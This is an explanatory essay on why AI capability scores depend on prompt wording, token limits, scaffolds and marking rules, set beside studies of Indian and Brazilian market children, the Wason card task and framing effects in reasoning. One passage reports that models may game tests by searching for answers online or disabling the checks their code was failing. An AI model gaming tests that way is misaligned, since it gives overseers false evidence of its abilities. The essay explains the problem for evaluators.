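# Why Measured AI Capability Depends on Task Framing and Format

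## What goes into a capability score

A capability score measures how well an AI model did on a set of test tasks. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and government testers use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The score depends partly on the model, but also on how the testers put the question, how much room they left for an answer and how they marked it. Similarly, a child who calculates correctly at an Indian market stall can fail comparable arithmetic on a school test.

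### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It uses a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between those units are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or correct solutions to mathematical problems. Two tests use the same model, in the strict sense, when they use the same weights.

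Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents the tester adds. The model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text so far, until it reaches a natural stop or a limit set by the tester. The steps a model writes out before its answer are part of its computation, so a tester who limits the length of the output can also limit how much of that computation the model completes.

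On its own, a model only produces text. To let it act, developers add a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or command line, feeds the results back into the prompt, and repeats this until the task is finished. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model and "harness" means scaffold. An agent's success therefore depends partly on the code developers wrote around the model.

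### One question, from wording to mark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, has 1,319 test questions. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must work out how much she makes a day. The question file, as the testing package EvalScope presents it, stores the answer, 18, and the working (16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars).

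The choice of task affects what the score measures. Here, a tester who wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic has chosen an arithmetic problem told as an English story, so the model could fail at either the arithmetic or the reading.

The wording and layout of the prompt also go into the score. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a ready-made version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, tells the model to solve the problem step by step and finish with a line containing "ANSWER:" followed by the result. By default, it also supplies ten solved examples. EvalScope's template asks for the final answer inside a box, written in a typesetting notation that mathematicians use. The question about the ducks and its answer of 18 dollars are the same in both versions, but the instructions differ.

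The tester then decides whether the model may use a calculator or web search, and how many tokens it may generate. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of the token limit by running Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on all 1,319 questions and changing only the maximum response length. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 0.08%, or one correct answer, with a limit of eight. Even with 256 tokens, which sounds reasonable for a school word problem, it scored only 51.55%, because 59.2% of its responses reached the limit before finishing.

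Suppose the model does finish. Its response is a passage of text, and a program has to find the answer in it. Verma tested this step too, by freezing one set of responses and letting three extraction rules loose on it:

| Extraction rule | Score on identical responses |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 90.37% |
| Take the number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.87% |
| Look for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise take the last number | 54.59% |

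The third rule did badly because it sometimes took the result of an intermediate step as the final answer. On Janet's problem, a rule like that could extract the nine eggs and mark a correct solution wrong.

Last, a marking rule compares the extracted answer with the stored one. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's software, offers several such rules. One searches the whole response for the stored answer, another checks only a given position, and a numerical option strips out currency signs and commas before comparing. These rules can also err in the model's favour. A plain search for "18" would accept a response that concluded "$180". Where a task has no short answer, testers may run the model's code against a set of checks or have a second language model grade the response.

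### The score as a function of three things

The word "configuration" covers everything fixed around the model in a test: prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and scoring. With that word in hand, the path from question to score fits in one line:

S(m, T, c) = (1/N) × [s(m, t₁, c) + s(m, t₂, c) + … + s(m, t_N, c)]

Here m is the model, T is a benchmark made up of the tasks t₁ to t_N, and c is the configuration. The term s(m, t, c) equals 1 if the marking rule accepts the response to task t, and 0 otherwise. Most testers sample the model's tokens partly at random, so S can vary between runs, and a careful tester averages over several. In Verma's experiment on length, S goes from 0.0008 to 0.9318 while m and T stay the same, so the whole difference comes from c.

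A headline figure is usually reported with the model and the benchmark, but not the configuration ("Qwen3-8B scores 93% on GSM8K"). Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, use a similar formula, with separate terms for the scaffold and the scorer. They point out that leaderboard results come from one fixed configuration but are interpreted as a property of the model.

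The omission sometimes matters very little. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, an organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, compared how four software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four used different prompts. But when Epoch AI varied the prompt and the degree of randomness for one of OpenAI's open models, the average scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions.

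Some published figures leave out even more. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities combines many benchmarks, using each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This sensibly captures the upper end of what a model can do, but the resulting number is labeled only with the model's name.

The omission is harder to excuse with agents, because the configuration includes software that may do part of the task. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark report should identify both the model and the harness. However, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that someone who plans to deploy a particular model inside a particular scaffold may want a score for the pair. For that purpose, m should stand for the whole agent. The score becomes misleading when a reader attributes it to the model alone.

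Testers have no settled convention for reporting all this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, the underlying ability to do a task, from performance, the behaviour shown on one occasion. The terms go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who knows the material but fails the exam out of nerves and another who knows nothing but passes by cheating.

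Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance from competence without using the word "knows", which one might object treats a model as a person. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Philosophers disagree about what such a capacity is, but the definition is enough to classify the cases here.

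Qwen3-8B with a limit of eight tokens resembles the nervous student, because the same weights solved over nine-tenths of the problems once the limit was removed. A model can also resemble the cheat if its training data included the test questions and answers, or if it finds a shortcut during the test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members are nine countries and the European Union, lists shortcuts such as searching for the answers online and disabling the checks that the model's code was failing.

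A score on one test records performance. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, which is broader than one score. Ascribing a capability to a model is a more modest claim than ascribing competence under ideal conditions, because the claim is limited to the stated conditions.

### Inferring too little and inferring too much

Readers of a score can mistakenly conclude that a model lacks an ability when the configuration caused it to fail, or that it has an ability when something else produced its success. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers guard almost exclusively against the second mistake, whereas psychologists who study people guard against both.

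Zhang and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, a benchmark on which an agent must download trade records page by page from a service that produces errors and duplicates, and then submit a clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The scores were close because the scaffold did the hard parts. It retried failed requests, fetched every page and removed the duplicates. The marking program checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the true ones, so a set of invented records received the same mark as the correct set.

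The researchers then let the models make the decisions and graded their submissions against the true records. Eight models that had looked alike now scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a companion test on seven models, neither change was enough by itself to separate them. This is an extreme case from one stylised benchmark. When the same team audited τ-bench, another benchmark for agents, they found that its official scorer did grade outcomes. A high score can therefore reflect real outcomes, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

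For everyday uses, inferring too much from a capability score is probably a more familiar problem than inferring too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

Underestimating a model can do more harm when the skill being tested is dangerous. If a test understates how well a model translates, customers miss out on a useful product until somebody tries it again. If a test understates how well a model breaks into computer networks, the developer may release it without safeguards, and the first person to find a better configuration may be an attacker, who has every reason to keep it secret. Overestimates can delay releases and restrict legitimate users, but a developer can lift a restriction after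 a better test, whereas it can't recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

There is also a logical point. Let c₀ be the tester's configuration, and consider all the configurations that an attacker could afford, c₀ among them. Then

S(m, T, c₀) ≤ the highest value of S(m, T, c) over those configurations.

If the marking is sound, one success shows that a working configuration exists, but a failure at c₀ does not rule out that the attacker could succeed with another configuration.

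Elicitation means trying to close that gap by using prompts, tools, budget or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line, and generating several responses and choosing the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. It also notes that malicious actors differ widely in their skill at elicitation and in the computing power they can pay for, so which configurations are relevant depends on which actors the testers are worried about.

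Testers can also take elicitation too far. NAAIMES warns that those who tune their settings too closely to particular questions will misestimate the model in a different way. No finite search covers every configuration, so developers have to decide how to act when some doubt remains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

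## Arithmetic at the market stall and on the school test

Millière and Rathkopf imagine a nervous student who knows the material but fails the exam. Researchers have found seemingly similar real cases among children who sell goods in street markets. These children do sums all day with money at stake, and many also do arithmetic at school, so researchers can watch the same child attempt similar problems in both settings.

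### Five vendors in Recife

The best-known study of this kind, *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985), tested only five children. The four boys and one girl, aged 9 to 15, sold goods such as coconuts and lemons in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, and had between one and eight years of schooling. An interviewer posed as a customer, asked what various purchases would cost and got the child to explain the answers. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test, with pencil and paper, built from problems that the child had already solved at the stall. Some appeared as bare sums, such as 105 + 105, and others as short stories about, for example, Mary buying bananas.

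At the stall, the children answered 98.2% of 63 questions correctly. On the formal test they solved 73.7% of the 61 word problems and only 36.8% of the 38 bare sums.

One 12-year-old had to price four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. At the stall, the child started from three coconuts, which cost 105, then added 30 and 5 to reach 140. On the formal test, the same child wrote that 35 × 4 was 200. The school method is to multiply 4 by 5, write down the 0 and carry the 2, then multiply 4 by 3 and add the 2, which gives 140. The child added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, which gives 200.

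A customer would soon object if a vendor charged 200 cruzeiros for those coconuts. Carraher and colleagues found no sign that the children checked whether their written answers made sense for the problem. Another child correctly gave 420 cruzeiros as the change from 500 for an 80-cruzeiro purchase, but later wrote that 420 + 80 was 130. When the tester asked about the sum aloud, the child counted up in hundreds and, after a false start, got 500.

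A sample of five children supports only weak statistical conclusions. The gap between the stall and the bare sums was still statistically significant, and the lowest score at the stall was higher than the highest score on the bare sums. The gap between the stall and the word problems was not significant. The researchers had altered some problems for the formal test, for instance by turning a subtraction into the matching addition, but the children did slightly better on those than on the unaltered ones. The coconuts themselves did not make the sums easier, since a child can't tell by looking at three coconuts that they cost 105 cruzeiros.

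### Potatoes and onions in Kolkata

Five children are enough to show that the split exists, but not how common it is or what causes it. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied 1,436 working children and 471 schoolchildren in Kolkata and Delhi. Their researchers also posed as shoppers, and bought two goods at a time in odd quantities. Suppose a shopper asks for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pays with a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out the following:

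- potatoes: 0.8 × 20 = 16 rupees
- onions: 1.4 × 15 = 21 rupees
- amount due: 16 + 21 = 37 rupees
- change: 200 − 37 = 163 rupees

The first study covered 201 children at 92 markets in Kolkata. Three pairs of shoppers visited each child. If the child got the amount due wrong, the shoppers asked for a second calculation without pointing out the mistake. By the second try, 95%, 97% and 98% of the children were correct on the three purchases. The second try made only a modest difference, as an earlier working paper on the same data, *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, reports first-try figures of 88%, 92% and 91%.

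The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard Indian test from the Annual Status of Education Report survey. Only 54% of the children could solve two subtractions with two-digit numbers, and 32% could also divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Indian schools teach this kind of subtraction in grade 2 and this kind of division in grade 4, and only 13% of the children said they had left school before the end of grade 4.

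On the school test, these children looked like ordinary weak pupils. In rural West Bengal, the state around Kolkata, 29% of fifth-graders could do similar division problems. A teacher who saw only the test results would have no reason to suspect that almost all of these children could work out the price of two purchases in their heads.

To check whether the children had trouble reading the questions or writing the answers, the researchers read similar problems aloud to 117 of them. Only 43% could subtract 29 from 53 by the second try, and 3% could divide 413 by 3. Most (61%) did not attempt the division.

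They did much better when the problem was about things or money. By the second try, 90% could say how many of 25 items remained after a customer bought 17, and 85% could say how many items 24 rupees would buy at 3 rupees each. The story probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because 24 ÷ 3 is in the times table, whereas 413 ÷ 3 leaves a remainder. According to the working paper itself, the division about money was easier.

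### Less familiar sales in Delhi

The second study repeated the exercise with 400 working children at 39 markets in Delhi, and the pattern was the same. By the second try, 96%, 99% and 97% of the children got the three real purchases right. Only 15% could solve the written division problem, and 11% could solve one that the researchers read aloud.

Banerjee and colleagues also described five imaginary sales, each further from what the child did that day. They later gave the same problems to 200 schoolchildren. Both groups had pen and paper and a second try.

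| Imaginary sale | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| One good from the child's stall, at that day's price | 96% | 96% |
| The same good at a new price | 88% | 98% |
| That good and an unfamiliar one, both at new prices | 69% | 96% |
| One new good in a different unit (by the piece instead of by weight, or the reverse) | 63% | 95% |
| Two new goods in the different unit | 61% | 94% |

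Changing the price alone lowered the working children's accuracy by eight percentage points. Adding a second good lowered it by another 19. The extra steps explain only part of this drop, because the same children priced two goods almost perfectly in real sales. In the imaginary sale they also had to remember two new prices and a product they did not sell. The children in Kolkata had similar trouble. When asked for the total price of 300 grams of oil at 100 rupees a kilogram and 800 grams of rice at 80 (94 rupees), 38% answered correctly on the first try and 54% by the second.

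The working children also turned to school methods, which they had not mastered, more often as the problems came to resemble schoolwork. Only 4% used pen and paper for a good from their own stall, compared with 29% for two goods in the familiar unit, 41% for two goods in the unfamiliar unit, and 58% for spoken sums with no context.

### Schoolchildren at a pretend market

The right-hand column of the table shows results for pupils in grades 8 and 9 at 20 government schools near the Delhi markets. They were about the same age as the working children but, on average, a full grade ahead. On the written division, 56% of the pupils succeeded, compared with 15% of the working children.

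The researchers then set up a pretend market in the classroom, with plastic goods and plastic money, and had the pupils play the seller. The pupils could use pen and paper and take as long as they liked. Only 63%, 51% and 69% of them got the amount due right in the three sales by the second try, although almost all of them had solved the imaginary sales. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the pupils struggled to combine several steps, but the imaginary sales with two goods also took several steps. The researchers admit that the pupils may have found the setting strange or been too excited by the game.

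In the third study, the researchers made the pretend market more like a real one. They tested 271 other schoolchildren, from grades 7 and 8, on sales about as difficult as those in the markets, took away the pen and paper, and set a limit of four minutes. Of these schoolchildren, 10% gave the correct change. Of the working children in this study, 85% got both the amount due and the change right in a real sale. When the researchers read out abstract subtractions and divisions and allowed pen and paper, the schoolchildren scored 59% and the working children 45%.

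Each group might have done badly because it felt out of place, so the researchers wrote a problem to suit both. It was a word problem, which schoolchildren solve all the time, about a calculation that working children do for a living. A boy called Vishal has 200 rupees to spend at a market where a kilogram of peas costs 100 rupees and a kilogram of tomatoes costs 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to work out how much money he had left. The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, which leaves 137. Without pen and paper, 36% of the working children solved it at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

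Some of the working children were still in school. They did almost twice as well on the abstract problems as those who had left, but the researchers found no sign that they did any better on the problem about Vishal.

The two kinds of arithmetic sometimes overlap. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, a study of children who sell sweets in Brazil, Geoffrey Saxe found that sellers who had been to school used limited parts of school mathematics in their work.

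### Two ways to calculate

Many of the working children rounded numbers and broke them up. To multiply 43 by 11, they would take 43 × 10 = 430 and add another 43 to get 473. Esther Duflo, one of the economists who ran the Indian studies, told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that instead of multiplying 490 by 20, a child might multiply 500 by 20 and subtract ten 20s to get 9,800. When the researchers asked the children in the third study how they had priced goods from their own stall, 44% described such methods for usual prices and 36% for new ones. Some also rounded the subtotals, as market sellers in India often do. For 0.7 kilograms of cauliflower at 20 rupees a kilogram, a child might charge 15 rupees instead of 14.

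The vendors in Recife used similar tricks. *Revisiting Mathematics in and out of School*, by Carraher and Schliemann, two of the researchers from the 1985 study, describes how a vendor might subtract 58 from 253. The vendor first takes away 53 to reach the round number 200, then takes away the remaining 5 to get 195. The school method subtracts column by column from right to left, borrowing from the next column when a digit is too small.

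Carraher and Schliemann decided that street and school arithmetic were closer than they had first thought, when they were tempted to call what they had found a "different mathematics", because any method that gives correct answers has to respect the same laws. Both ways of subtracting, for instance, rely on being able to break a number into parts and regroup them without changing the total. The vendors used this fact without being able to state it. They also often multiplied by repeated addition, which is slow and becomes impractical with large numbers.

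The Indian schoolchildren used far more laborious methods than the working children. On the written exercises in the second study, they wrote an average of 102 numbers and 22 operations each, compared with about 20 and five for the working children who wrote anything. To work out 24 × 8, many would write out eight 24s and add them up, or make tally marks and count. Nearly half of the schoolchildren repeated an operation they had already done. These methods can give the right answer with enough time and paper, but they are of little use when customers are waiting.

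Abhijit Banerjee, another of the economists, told MIT News that the pupils "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it." That may be a little harsh on pupils who solved 96% of the imaginary sales, but it fits the way they worked. The school method of multiplication splits numbers into tens and units, and a pupil who understood why it worked should see that 11 × 43 is easy.

The researchers tested this by comparing sums that invite rounding, such as those with a number ending in 1 or 9, with sums of similar size that do not. The schoolchildren got 75% of the sums that invited rounding right and 74% of the others. The working children got 67% and 64% right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There is therefore only weak evidence that the working children used their good market tricks on abstract sums.

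Banerjee and colleagues think that working children do badly on abstract problems because they resort to school methods they have only half learned, whereas schoolchildren do badly on market problems because they know no other methods. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a child who gets stuck with the school method wouldn't switch to the one that works at the stall, a puzzle already raised in the working paper.

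### Other explanations

The researchers tested several simpler explanations for the gap.

**Memory.** A vendor might know the usual prices by heart. The shoppers avoided common amounts such as half a kilogram, and different pairs asked for different amounts. The children could also price many goods that they had never sold. In Kolkata, those who sold by weight did better on the sale of oil and rice than those who sold by the piece, with 49% against 27% correct at the first try. Sellers by weight meet many more combinations of price and quantity, so they have more need to calculate. (Families may also pick the better calculators for that work.)

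In Kolkata, someone else helped the child in 2% to 5% of the purchases, and no child used pencil and paper. In Delhi, 2% of the children had help, one child used a calculator, and none wrote anything down.

Children can lose money by making a mistake at the stall, but not on a researcher's test. In the second study, the researchers offered about half of the working children, chosen at random, 10 rupees for each correct answer. The offer made no detectable difference to their results on the school test. In the third study, some schoolchildren earned tokens for correct answers and could exchange them for gifts, while the others received a fixed gift. Tying gifts to correct answers made no detectable difference either.

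Working children may freeze from stress when a stranger gives them a test that reminds them of failing at school. The researchers randomly divided 372 of them into four groups. One group started with market problems, another heard praise for market children's mental arithmetic, a third got both, and the fourth got neither. The first three groups had stress scores 0.17 to 0.32 standard deviations lower than the fourth group's, but did no better on abstract subtraction. Their average subtraction scores were slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance. This counts against stress as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because the treatments were mild and only the largest of the three stress reductions was statistically clear.

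The researchers gave some working children a hint that recast an abstract problem in a familiar setting, and gave others a hint to round the numbers. The first hint changed the children's success rate by −2 percentage points and the second by +1, neither distinguishable from zero. If the children had the skill and merely failed to see that it applied, the hints should have helped.

Some of the schoolchildren got hints on the problem about Vishal. One group was told to break it into smaller parts, and another was also told to round. After a second attempt, 5% of those who got both hints had the right answer, compared with 50% of the working children who got the same hints. The hints don't seem to have helped the schoolchildren, since those who got a second attempt without hints did just as well.

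The working children had a skill that worked well under some conditions, and a few sentences from a researcher were not enough to extend it to others. A student who fails a test because of nerves has everything needed to pass and would do so on a calmer day. If the working children were like that, encouragement, money or a reminder of the market should have brought out at least some of the missing ability. The researchers tried all three, and the gap stayed. It is therefore too simple to say that the children could "really" do school arithmetic and the test hid it, although it would be even more wrong to conclude from the test that they could not calculate.

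However, the hints were brief and confined to a single session, so they provide little evidence about what a term of good teaching could do. Duflo also told The Hechinger Report that schools should not respond by switching to concrete problems alone, since the children who were best at those could not solve the abstract ones.

### What the comparison leaves open

Child labour is illegal in India, so there is no list of working children from which to draw a random sample. The researchers went to markets they could find and approached children who appeared to be selling on their own. In Kolkata they excluded 84 of the 285 children they approached from the analysis, mostly because the child left the stall before the third purchase. According to the working paper, these children had done worse in the purchases they completed. The 95% to 98% success rates therefore describe the better sellers,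 but this does not explain why those same sellers did so badly on the school test.

The comparison between working children and schoolchildren is less reliable. The two groups differed in schooling, experience and probably much else, including whatever leads a family to send a child to work. The studies did not randomly assign children to markets or classrooms, so they cannot show how much of the difference in arithmetic comes from working in a market.

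The tasks differed in arithmetic as well as setting. The school test used division with remainders, while the sales used multiplication, addition and subtraction. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the sales were, if anything, harder because they took several steps. That is reasonable, but unlike the Recife researchers, they did not give the same child the same numbers at the stall and on the school test.

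The market and school problems were also marked differently. In Delhi, the researchers accepted prices that a seller had rounded by one rupee or to a multiple of five, so for an exact price of 35.5 rupees they counted both 30 and 40 as correct. This was reasonable because sellers do round this way, and the researchers applied the same rule to the schoolchildren's pretend and imaginary sales. A long division problem, however, requires an exact answer. Generous marking may therefore explain a little of the gap between a working child's market and school scores, though surely not most of it.

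The schoolchildren scored 96% on the imaginary sales, while the working children averaged 76%. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that each group fails at what the other does well, because the schoolchildren could do the arithmetic of buying and selling when they had paper and plenty of time. Their very low scores, 10% at the second pretend market and 1% on the problem about Vishal, came when the researchers took the paper away. The abstract problems on which they beat the working children in the same study allowed paper. So when the ranking of the two groups reversed, both the setting and the access to paper had changed.

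One experiment in the third study comes close to isolating the effect of the setting. The researchers gave children spoken additions and multiplications with the same numbers, either as bare sums or as problems about something concrete. Working children got 64% of the bare sums and 72% of the concrete problems right, while schoolchildren got 78% and 73%. The concrete context alone therefore raised working children's scores by eight points and lowered schoolchildren's by five, both far smaller differences than the gap between the market stall and the school test.

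## Other experiments in which the setting changes who succeeds

The market studies changed several things at once, including the place, the person asking and whether the child had paper. Psychologists have run more controlled experiments, in which people fail one version of a task and pass another that requires the same or nearly the same reasoning. People fail these tasks for different reasons, so different changes help them.

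### Four cards and an underage drinker

In the 1960s, the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check the claim.

The right choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over, since a consonant may have an even number too. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, a study of who can solve such problems, reports that only five of the first 128 students to whom Wason gave the puzzle got it right. Nearly half (46%) chose A and 4, and another 33% chose A alone.

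Putting a reasoning problem in an everyday setting has helped some groups of people but not others. In *Natural and Contrived Experience in a Reasoning Problem*, Wason and Shapiro (1971) gave 16 students a rule about travelling to different cities, and ten solved the problem, compared with two of the 16 who got an abstract version. Richard Griggs and James Cox, of the University of Florida, found no such improvement when they tried the travel rule on American students, or when they tried a rule about postage on sealed letters that had worked in Britain. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, the postage rule helped older British people, who had known a real rule like it, but not younger ones.

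In 1982, Griggs and Cox used a rule their students certainly knew. The students imagined they were police officers in a bar, enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card stood for one customer, with the drink on one side and the age on the other. The visible sides showed a beer, a soft drink, an age above the limit and an age below it. The students had to check the beer drinker's age and the underage customer's drink, which are the logical counterparts of A and 7. Three-quarters of them got this right, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

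Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments with the puzzle. Among the four most common selections of cards, the right pair made up 19% with abstract rules, 29% with everyday rules and 64% with rules about what someone may or must do. The last figure may be so much higher partly because the question has changed. Wason's participants had to find out whether a rule was true, whereas the police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people breaking it.

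Griggs and Cox attributed the students' success to memory, since a student who has seen underage drinking, or done it, can remember what breaking the rule looks like. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued instead that humans have evolved a routine for catching cheats. The routine applies to "social contracts", meaning rules that let people take a benefit only if they give something up or meet a requirement. It checks anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not done what the rule requires. Cosmides reviewed earlier experiments and found a large improvement in all 16 that used a social contract, but no improvement in 14 of the 19 that used other everyday rules.

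In the bar scenario, the cards this routine selects are also the logically correct ones. To separate the routine from logic, Cosmides reversed the rule to "If you pay the cost, then you take the benefit". The cheat is still the person who took the benefit without paying, but logic now requires the other two cards. Cosmides predicted that people would look for the cheat and so choose the logically wrong cards, even when the rule was unfamiliar. She reported that all eight of her critical tests favoured her theory over its rivals.

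Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued that people learn general rules about permissions from experience and don't need an evolved ability to detect cheats. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the puzzle, a number they called "embarrassing for cognitive science". But if Cosmides is even partly right, solving the bar version does not show the general logical ability that the abstract version requires, because the story prompts people to use a different method, which gives the same answer on this rule but would give a wrong one on the reversed rule.

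### Percentages and counts of people

Suppose that 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

In a study by David Eddy, 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer to a problem like this between 70% and 80%. The right answer is about 8%. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

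(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

The same problem looks much easier as a count of people. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and eight of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive tests, of which eight belong to women with cancer:

8 / (8 + 95) = 0.078

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked on every problem twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. Some versions gave three pieces of information, as above, and others combined these into two. With percentages, the two were the share of women who test positive (10.3%) and the share who both have cancer and test positive (0.8%). With counts, they were 103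 and 8 out of every 1,000 women.

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was exact, apart from rounding, and the student showed valid working that led to it.

| Version | Three pieces of information | Two pieces of information |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 16% correct | 28% correct |
| Counts | 46% correct | 50% correct |

Counts save work because the student no longer has to multiply the percentages, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the versions with two pieces of information, the student only has to divide 0.8 by 10.3 with percentages or 8 by 103 with counts, and students still did better with counts by 22 percentage points. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that whole numbers are easier to work with than fractions. Students were also asked different final questions. With percentages, they were asked for the chance that one woman had cancer, and with counts,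 they were asked how many women in a new group had it.

A second experiment, with 15 students at the University of Konstanz, tested whether describing groups of people was enough to help students solve the problems. Some problems gave the chance that one woman would test positive, and others gave the percentage of women who would. Students solved 66 of the first kind correctly and 60 of the second, so mentioning many women made almost no difference when they still had to multiply percentages.

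Psychologists call an obstacle like this an auxiliary demand, meaning something a test requires that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Whether percentages are an auxiliary demand depends on what the tester wants to know. They are one in a test of whether people can reason from evidence at all, but not in a test of whether physicians can do their job, which includes reading medical papers full of percentages.

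Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare posing the problem in percentages to feeding Roman numerals into a system that multiplies ordinary numbers. The system would produce mostly garbage even though it could multiply. This is a good argument against inferring inability from the percentage versions, but it doesn't show that everyone has the ability, since about half of the answers were still wrong with counts. Medical training doesn't close the gap either, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians also reached the right answer 46% of the time with counts. In a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, average success rates were lower, at 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities, but people still did better with counts.

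### A teddy bear disturbs the counters

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used the following task to study how children understand number. An adult lays out two equal rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Young children often reply that the longer row now has more. Piaget concluded that they had not yet grasped conservation, the principle that rearranging things does not change how many there are.

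James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that some of these children understood number but misunderstood the adult. When an adult asks a question, deliberately changes something in front of a child and then asks the same question again, it is natural to assume that the change matters. In *Conservation Accidents* (1974), they described a version in which a "naughty teddy" escaped from its box and messed up one of the rows, which gave the adult a reason to ask again other than wanting a different answer.

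The researchers tested 80 children aged four to six. After the bear's accident, a clear majority said the rows still had the same number, but only a minority did when the adult had moved the counters on purpose. Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant later found that children also made fewer mistakes if the adult asked the question only once, after the rearrangement, which supports the idea that repeating the question misleads them.

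But some children may have said "the same" because they were watching the naughty bear and hadn't noticed what happened to the counters. In 1986, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye had the bear change the number of counters, and found that children then tended to do worse. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that the standard task underestimates some children, but it probably overestimates how many.

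### How would a fool do it?

A tester and an adult taking the test can also disagree about what counts as a sensible answer. In the 1960s, Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and colleagues studied reasoning among the Kpelle, a farming people in Liberia. In one task, they laid out 20 familiar objects that a Western psychologist would sort into categories such as foods and tools. Psychologists generally took sorting by category as a sign of more advanced thinking than sorting by use.

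Kpelle adults tended to group objects by use, putting a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange. Glick later reported that one man kept saying a wise man would do it this way. When the exasperated experimenter asked how a fool would do it, the man made four neat piles sorted by category, such as foods and tools.

The man had the ability the test was meant to measure, but he thought using it here would be foolish. His case shows that a person who sorts by use may still be able to sort by category. This is a single anecdote, so we can't infer from it how many Kpelle adults could have done the same.

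Cole, Sharp and Lave reported more systematic studies from Yucatán, Mexico, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Education*. When people sorted 20 pictures, those with more schooling kept more closely to categories, while uneducated adults sorted by a mix of category and use. Schooling made no difference on a different task, in which participants picked two items that belonged with a third. The researchers suspected this was because people could reach the answer counted as correct by thinking about use, at which the Mayan farmers were "experts".

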